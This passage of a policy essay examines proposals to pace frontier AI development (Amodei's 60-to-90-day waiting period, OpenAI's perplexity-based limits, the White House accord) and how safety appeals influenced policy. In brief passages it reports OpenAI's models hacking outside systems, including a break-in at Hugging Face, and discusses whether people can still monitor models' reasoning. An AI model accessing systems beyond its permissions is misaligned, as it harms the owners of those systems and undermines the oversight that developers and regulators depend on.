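5. Pacing: the government would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

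The government could block a company's internal training and use of a model, as well as its commercial release. This is the largest change from June, and it would have given officials some authority over the OpenAI prototype. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well. He supports the power anyway, since the alternative is to let companies weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

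Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the fifth principle and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, much as Dean and Larsen have proposed. One advantage of a cap is that an inspector can count chip-hours. Under Amodei's version, an official has to decide whether a company's safeguards have improved enough, and the company will usually know more about this than the official.

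Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every safety rule. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, includes the passage and agrees with it. This matters because an industry that accepts regulation often asks for protection from lawsuits in return, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it offered the government voluntary access to its models.

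### How the waiting period would work

AI companies have used AI for years to filter training data and to make the mathematics on their chips more efficient. A law banning all use of AI in AI research would forbid a lot of harmless work like this. Amodei therefore looked for a line somewhere between such work and what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model might build its successor, which would build the next one, with nobody understanding the results. He thinks no company should attempt that.

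He proposes that a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. The delay would give people time to study the new model before it influenced the next one.

Suppose a company finishes a better model every 60 days. With no waiting period, it can immediately use each model to help develop the next. With a 14-day wait, the newest model is available for research on 46 of every 60 days, so the company loses little. With a 60-day wait, each model becomes available just as the company finishes a better one, so all research relies on the previous generation. Research still continues, so even a long wait slows self-improvement without stopping it.

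Lifland and his colleagues used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait. They generously assumed that the law took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Their median estimates were a delay of about two months in the full automation of AI research and three and a half to five months in the automation of nearly all office work, but the distributions were very wide. Lifland finds the idea promising but wants a longer wait.

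The rule would need careful drafting, because a company could release many small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also relabel capability research as safety work, as it could under a quota for safety spending. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this, since they would see what the company was using a new model for.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and forbids only research meant to improve future models' capabilities. Parekh reports that Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei promised in September.

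By Lifland's estimates, a 14-day wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of office work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept to it as progress accelerated. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime. Investors do not seem to have worried much, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

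### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also appeared on 30 November. They still consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. They want every frontier company to make the same commitment.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two proposed principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each successive threshold. Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

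To measure progress towards a threshold, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To calculate its perplexity, a researcher takes the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that really came next, multiplies them together, takes the root that matches the number of tokens, and divides 1 by the result. Suppose that a passage has four tokens and that the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4:

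1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/256

The fourth root of 1/256 is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A limit on how smart models may become would therefore be a minimum perplexity.

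A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text, and that the techniques developers add later mainly put that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors where the company stands. From these scores, METR calculated that the logarithm of perplexity, which researchers call loss, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This further supports Amodei's claim that progress has sped up.

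In a comment reprinted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee pointed out that a limit on perplexity, unlike a compute threshold, would not weaken as training algorithms became more efficient. The employee doubted, however, that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development.

Scores are hard to compare across companies because they depend on the text being predicted and on how each company splits it into tokens. Source code, for example, is more predictable than poetry. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's own code, which rivals can't use. To compare companies fairly, an inspector would need to test them all on the same secret set of texts, which none of them had trained on.

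A more serious problem, which compute thresholds share, is that developers keep improving a model after it has learned to predict text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open reasoning models that had the same perplexity but were released at different times. Their scores on an index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the best models gained 10 points a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would still gain about 5. A cap on perplexity could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models. Ivanov is not sure that it does. Companies might also put much more effort into these later improvements if a cap left them nothing else to improve.

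OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor a model, and perplexity doesn't measure that either. Two models with the same score could differ in how honestly they write out their reasoning. Somebody would have to work out the score at which monitoring usually starts to fail, and revise it as models and monitoring methods change.

The table compares the two companies' proposals.

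| | Amodei's outline for a law | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | How soon a new model may help to improve later ones, and whether a dangerous model may go ahead at all | How capable a model may become relative to people |
| First limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Not given |
| Who would check | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not given |
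| What would happen to a company that exceeded the limit | The government could block training, internal use or release | Not given |

OpenAI also leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should eventually exceed human intelligence, but doesn't suggest how. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the text, since a limit doesn't forbid anything if it has no number and nobody checks compliance. But if governments supplied both, OpenAI's second principle could be stricter than Amodei's waiting period, because a waiting period always ends, whereas a company that never showed adequate safeguards could never pass the threshold.

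### The White House accord

The Trump administration had already given its answer. On 29 September the president and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that a company should have:

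1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from entering other people's systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
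4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that managers act.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, and the structure is sensible for checking whether a company follows its own rules. Amodei cites the third layer with approval, and it resembles what he wants from embedded evaluators. The fourth goes beyond the 2023 voluntary commitments, which did not involve boards. After an accident, a director who had received a written warning would find it harder to claim not to have known about the risk.

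But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledged in the text that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

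On the day the accord was signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the case shows that the accord is weakest when executives choose to go ahead despite warnings. Its controls are good at getting warnings to them, but nobody outside the company can stop them.

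### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers usually pay more for less. Companies can often set technical standards together, but an agreement to delay better products looks much more like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

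On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. To win, they will need to show that the companies had an agreement, because it is legal for four executives to each conclude that AI is moving too fast and say so in public. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from meeting, because a judge may later order them to hand over notes of their discussions.

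In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the problem. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption for safety talks could also shield talks about prices. Guidance could clarify which subjects companies can safely discuss and would help them share test methods, but it probably wouldn't protect a joint decision to delay new models for three months.

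A waiting period set by law would avoid most of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government rather than following an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI's proposed limits are more exposed to it, since Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on them.

### What Congress was considering

Leaders in Congress had put more effort into blocking state AI laws than into writing federal ones, and they did not quickly adopt a limit on the pace of AI development. The narrower proposals under discussion in late 2026 included a safety bill that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were working on, a House draft by Obernolte and Trahan, and a draft by Anthropic.

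Amodei also supports three bills on China and advanced chips, which Mowshowitz lists as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. They would not slow any American company directly. Amodei argues that America can be careful if it keeps a comfortable lead, and that limiting China's supply of chips protects that lead. This part of his programme probably has the best chance of becoming law in the short term, because supporters can attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. On 3 December legislators were still considering stricter chip controls for that bill, according to The Washington Sun.

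Democratic control of Congress from January makes compulsory testing more likely, but overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house. So a law like Amodei's probably needs either Trump to change his mind or a bipartisan majority much larger than any AI safety bill has yet attracted.

### Who should set the pace, and is slowing enough?

Sacks objects that legislation would impose a fixed compliance cost and that a company worried about its own models can slow down without being asked. The first objection is reasonable for audits and paperwork, especially if lawmakers set the compute threshold as low as Anthropic's draft does. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would delay a company rather than add to its legal fees, and would mainly affect whoever had just built the most capable model.

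Anthropic has partly confirmed the second objection by slowing down voluntarily. But it accepted 14 days for itself while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone. The difference roughly indicates how much caution the company thinks it can exercise while its rivals are free to carry on, and it is the best argument for a law.

David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects that AI companies should not set the pace at all. His objection applies most directly to OpenAI's proposal, in which competing companies would agree on their own limits. Amodei would give the decision to a government agency, but his company chose the starting figure of 60 to 90 days and drafted a bill for Congress to work from. Legislators could address Karpf's objection by setting the numbers themselves, with advice from people who own no shares in AI companies. They would still depend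 on the companies for much of the evidence, unless embedded evaluators also reported to the government.

Other critics think that slowing down is not enough. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's September plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when "you need to stop the car!" After reading the November essay, he decided that slowing to 85 was a fairer comparison. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and some critical level of capability, in which case a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

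Mowshowitz separately criticizes Anthropic's strategy of being a leading company so that others copy its safety practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the strategy improves safety too little to justify the faster development.

Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development. He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

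Lifland disagrees mainly about how long that would take. He expects researchers to need many years, rather than one or two, to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI's help. That is longer than America's lead over China, so he doubts that a slowdown in one country could be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as America could without losing, while also trying to slow China down.

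## How much have the appeals influenced policy?

The appeals helped put the dangers of advanced AI on governments' agendas in 2023, and several leaders quoted one of them word for word. It is much harder to show that they changed a law. They coincided with new products, alarming incidents and heavy press coverage, so a law passed after a letter was not necessarily a result of it. OpenAI released GPT-4 about a week before the pause letter. In May 2023, Hinton announced that he had left Google, the Senate questioned Altman, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk. A legislator who took up AI that summer may have been reacting to any of these events, or to using ChatGPT.

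### What would count as evidence

An appeal can influence policy in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence behind.

| Kind of influence | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Getting a subject discussed | Officials cite the appeal, and attention rises faster than earlier trends and other events would predict |
| Supplying wording | A phrase or clause appears in the appeal first, and later in a speech, bill or law |
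| Changing votes | Legislators switch sides and give the appeal as a reason, or vote differently from similar colleagues whom the signers never contacted |
| Changing company conduct | A company does something costly that it had not already planned |

The big letters of 2023 made news around the world within days, so there is no good comparison group for the cleanest test of their influence, which would compare legislators who had heard of a letter with similar ones who had not. That leaves what political scientists call process tracing, which means checking speeches, drafts and records of meetings for evidence of each step between a supposed cause and its result.

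There is little evidence that the appeals changed votes or company conduct. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite letters from Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 AI company employees, and no company paused when asked to in 2023. In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators much wider access on the same day that Amodei called for it, but he may already have been planning this. There is better evidence that the appeals influenced policy discussion and wording.

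### Three leaders quote the same sentence

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). Nine days later, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, read it to the United Nations, according to the transcript (*Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, 2023). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also quoted it on 26 October (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

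Politicians drew different conclusions from the statement. Von der Leyen wanted lawmakers to quickly adopt the AI Act, which her Commission had proposed two years before the statement. Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, but said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Dowden told the UN that "despite the entreaties we saw from some experts earlier in the year", he did not believe governments could hold back AI development. He was probably thinking of the pause letter. Because the statement proposes no policy, it is easy to quote in support of almost any policy, including one that some of its signers thought much too weak.

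Sunak also explained why the statement had impressed him, saying that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". This is good evidence that the company heads' signatures mattered, or at least that he expected them to matter to his audience. It doesn't show that the statement caused his decisions, since he had announced his AI safety summit in June.

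Transcripts are worth checking here, because *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a law article arguing that states have a duty to regulate AI, presents the sentence as Dowden's own warning, when he was quoting the signers. The article also cites the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who spoke in January 2024 of an "existential threat" from AI developed without guardrails. His theme was similar to the signers', but he could have got it from many places.

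### How Britain turned to AI safety

Britain offers the best chance to trace an appeal's influence step by step. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of the country's AI policy, says the government was mainly interested in growth when the pause letter appeared. A government white paper that month called it "premature" to regulate large models specifically. The government then gave £100 million to a new taskforce, whose main job was to build British capabilities and encourage businesses and public services to adopt AI.

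In Parliament, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak, discussed existential risk and suggested that Britain lead an international summit. They signed the extinction statement the same month. In June Sunak announced the summit, and his government refocused the taskforce on safety under a new leader, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute.

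The sequence of events is short and has few gaps, so the appeals very likely contributed to the summit. But the same executives made their case in public and in private within a few weeks, and a private meeting with a prime minister may well have more influence than a signature. The idea of a summit also predated the appeals, as a House of Lords committee had proposed in 2018 that a global one be held in London by the end of 2019.

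Critics of the appeals sometimes credit them with more influence than their organisers do. Bristow and colleagues describe the complaint that people worried about extinction have been unusually good at getting allies into influential positions and at framing how governments respond. Hogarth's appointment fits that description. But although the British government held a summit, set up an institute and began discussing a new subject, its regulation stayed about as hands-off as before.

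### Which words reached the law?

The extinction statement's wording made its way into speeches much more easily than into laws. Druzin and colleagues examined President Biden's executive order, the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty, and concluded that none directly addresses the risk of extinction. Later texts come a little closer. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to consider loss of control, and California's SB 53 counts some losses of control as reportable incidents.

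The research paper *Frontier AI Regulation* supplied a more durable term, "frontier AI", which became common after the paper came out in July 2023, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts. Four American developers named their new industry body the Frontier Model Forum, and the British government renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Lawmakers in California and New York later wrote rules for "frontier" developers. The term also implied a narrow policy, because a law about frontier models leaves most AI companies alone. This appealed to legislators who feared hurting start-ups and to large companies that preferred rules for a few future models to rules for everything they sold.

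For actual clauses, the clearest influence is still Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, which mostly made the bill milder.

### Counting speeches and news stories

Politicians' interest in AI was growing well before the letters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that bills, committee reports and research reports from the US Congress of 2019–20 mentioned AI more than three times as often as those from the previous Congress. Members introduced 173 bills that dealt with or mentioned AI.

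The growth has also continued since 2023. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. The share that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The study has no figures from before 2023, so it can't show whether the letters caused a jump. But if the letters had been the main reason for politicians' interest, that interest should have faded as people forgot them.

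Chueri and Törnberg also used a language model to classify what politicians wanted to do about AI's effects on work. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55.2% involved encouraging or investing in AI, while 21.8% involved regulating or restricting it. Governing parties favoured adoption more than opposition parties did, even after the analysis controlled for ideology and country. These figures cover only speeches about work, and politicians may speak differently about biological weapons. Still, the figures suggest that parliaments have not been talking mostly about danger.

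News coverage changed faster. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, gathered 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, and the share containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Together these figures imply that articles with such language went from about 50 a month to about 377. Most of that increase would have happened even if the share had stayed the same, simply because there were so many more articles about AI:

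842 × 37.7% ≈ 317 a month

Roughly four-fifths of the growth in alarming articles came from the general boom in AI news. Two readers also examined 400 sentences containing language about danger. The share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds, partly because of worries about fraud and exam cheating, which were not the main concern of either 2023 letter.

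Ryazanov and colleagues divided their data at ChatGPT's launch, and the pause letter falls in the middle of the later period. The extinction statement appeared the day before the data ended. A weekly count around each letter would be more informative, though GPT-4's release would still complicate the pause letter's result.

The Swedish debate is interesting because Max Tegmark, who initiated the pause letter, is Swedish and sometimes appears in the national media. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Concrete, short-term risks were central to 31 of them. Hypothetical or existential risks were central to 11, none of which were written by politicians. The sample is small, but it suggests that national politicians may not take up a subject even when academics in their own country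 are writing about it.

It is also hard to prove critics' claim that talk of extinction distracted lawmakers from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of their argument and finds it largely unsupported. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also found little evidence that such talk distracts ordinary readers from present harms.

### Who was in the room?

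Testifying at a hearing gives a signer much more influence than signing a statement online. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including those where Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped their statements and the senators' responses into themes. She counts 21 witnesses in one place and 16 participants in another, ten of them from the technology industry, so the industry supplied between about half and five-eighths of the witnesses.

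Leach found that senators often repeated the industry's claims about AI's benefits without the qualifications, and tended to treat AI's development as inevitable. Bengio and Russell had both signed the pause letter, but at their hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He held hearings on the experts' fears and drafted a licensing plan, but he never treated a pause, their best-known request, as a real option.

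Leach is openly critical of the industry, and another reader might group the same statements differently. It is also unclear how much the letters influenced the invitations, since Bengio, Russell and the company heads were obvious witnesses anyway.

### What the polls asked

Several polls found support for the appeals' requests. The table shows the three that most closely match a particular letter. Its sources are YouGov (2023), Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) and, for the Future of Life Institute's poll, Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (2025).

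| Date | Sponsor | Sample | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 US adults | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% |
| 14 April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults | A temporary pause on certain types of AI research | 51% |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | US adults | No superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable | 64% |

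The first two results differ by 18 percentage points, although the polls were only eleven days apart and Rethink Priorities intended its poll partly as a repeat of YouGov's. Americans probably didn't change their minds that quickly, so the gap suggests that results can depend heavily on the sample and how the question is asked.

The wording of YouGov's question could have pushed people towards agreement. It began by saying that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no opposing view. YouGov then tested three versions on different groups. When the question didn't mention the letter, 58% supported a pause, compared with 60% and 61% for the two versions with more context. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether the pause letter persuaded people, and the effect was tiny. Perhaps some respondents already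 knew about the letter and were influenced by it, but more likely many were already uneasy about AI.

A poll's sponsor also matters. AI Impacts, a research group, warns that several organisations that poll on AI, including Rethink Priorities, may have agendas. It describes another sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, as an advocacy group for caution. The institute's poll found that 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it.

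The Future of Life Institute surveyed support for its own superintelligence statement and released the results with it. According to Nolan, only 5% of respondents supported the current unregulated development of advanced AI. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure seems to include everyone who didn't choose that option, even people with no opinion. A fairer summary is that 64% wanted proof of safety first.

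A poll taken after a letter can't show that the letter influenced opinion unless the pollster also asked the same questions beforehand or withheld the letter from some respondents. Elsey and Moss polled 2,503 Americans for Rethink Priorities in the days after the extinction statement. They noted that the public debate about reducing AI risk was only just beginning, and they expected current events and media coverage to keep shaping opinion.

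Politicians also consider whether an issue changes votes. Most people will agree that a dangerous technology should be made safe, since agreeing requires nothing of them. In the poll on the 2026 midterms, more voters cited corruption or the cost of living than AI. A senator risks little by disappointing voters on a policy they support but rarely think about, particularly if its opponents have well-funded lobbyists.

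### Do the signers speak for their field?

Dowden quoted the extinction statement and called it an "expert consensus". Sunak was more careful. He told his audience that some experts thought humanity would never lose control of AI, and surveys support his description of expert opinion.

Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers. More than a third of respondents, though still a minority, thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey came before ChatGPT and both letters, so this fear did not start with the letters.

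In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most wanted more research on reducing AI's risks, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The extinction statement therefore represented the views of a large part of the field, while calls for a pause had a much weaker claim to do so. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer long questionnaires about its future, which would make both surveys overstate the field's concern.

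In the Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues attributed 15 opinion pieces to computer scientists, of which 13 were about short-term risks and none was about long-term ones. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of the academic pieces on existential danger, and one mathematician wrote four of them. Some prominent computer scientists, such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell, share this fear, but a politician who hears repeatedly from the same few people may overestimate how common it is.

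### Rival explanations

ChatGPT and its successors are the most obvious alternative cause of policy changes. In Europe, both the Council and Parliament's negotiators had drafted rules for general-purpose AI before the pause letter appeared, so the AI Act would probably have covered these models without the letter, though perhaps less strictly.

The influence of elections on policy is the easiest to separate from that of the appeals. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, even though scientists were still giving the same warnings.

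Competition with China alone explains some American policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. The rivalry has also worked against the appeals. In the hearings Leach studied, an Nvidia executive urged senators to balance security concerns against preserving America's lead, and the head of another AI company warned them not to copy China's regulations. It is hard to say how many politicians would have accepted stricter rules if China had been far behind, since some may simply dislike regulation.

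For 2026, nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the appeals from those of incidents. The employees' statement on pacing, Amodei's September essay and the White House accord all came soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. One comparison suggests that the incident had more influence. Altman, Amodei and Bengio asked the Senate for independent checks in 2023, and three years later the federal government had still not made them compulsory. Within ten weeks of the disclosure, six companies had agreed to outside auditors, though only voluntarily. But people had been asking for outside audits for years, and such appeals can give politicians a proposal to adopt when an incident makes them want to act.

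Industry money is the hardest rival explanation to assess. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became weaker while companies were lobbying, but a governor who cuts a bill after meeting lobbyists may already have agreed with them. Industry spending also sometimes fails, as it did when the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws. Appeals and money can also come from the same source. Anthropic's chief executive writes some of the most prominent appeals, and his company funds a campaign for AI regulation. If Congress passes a law like the one he wants, it will be hard to tell how much his arguments contributed and how much the money did.
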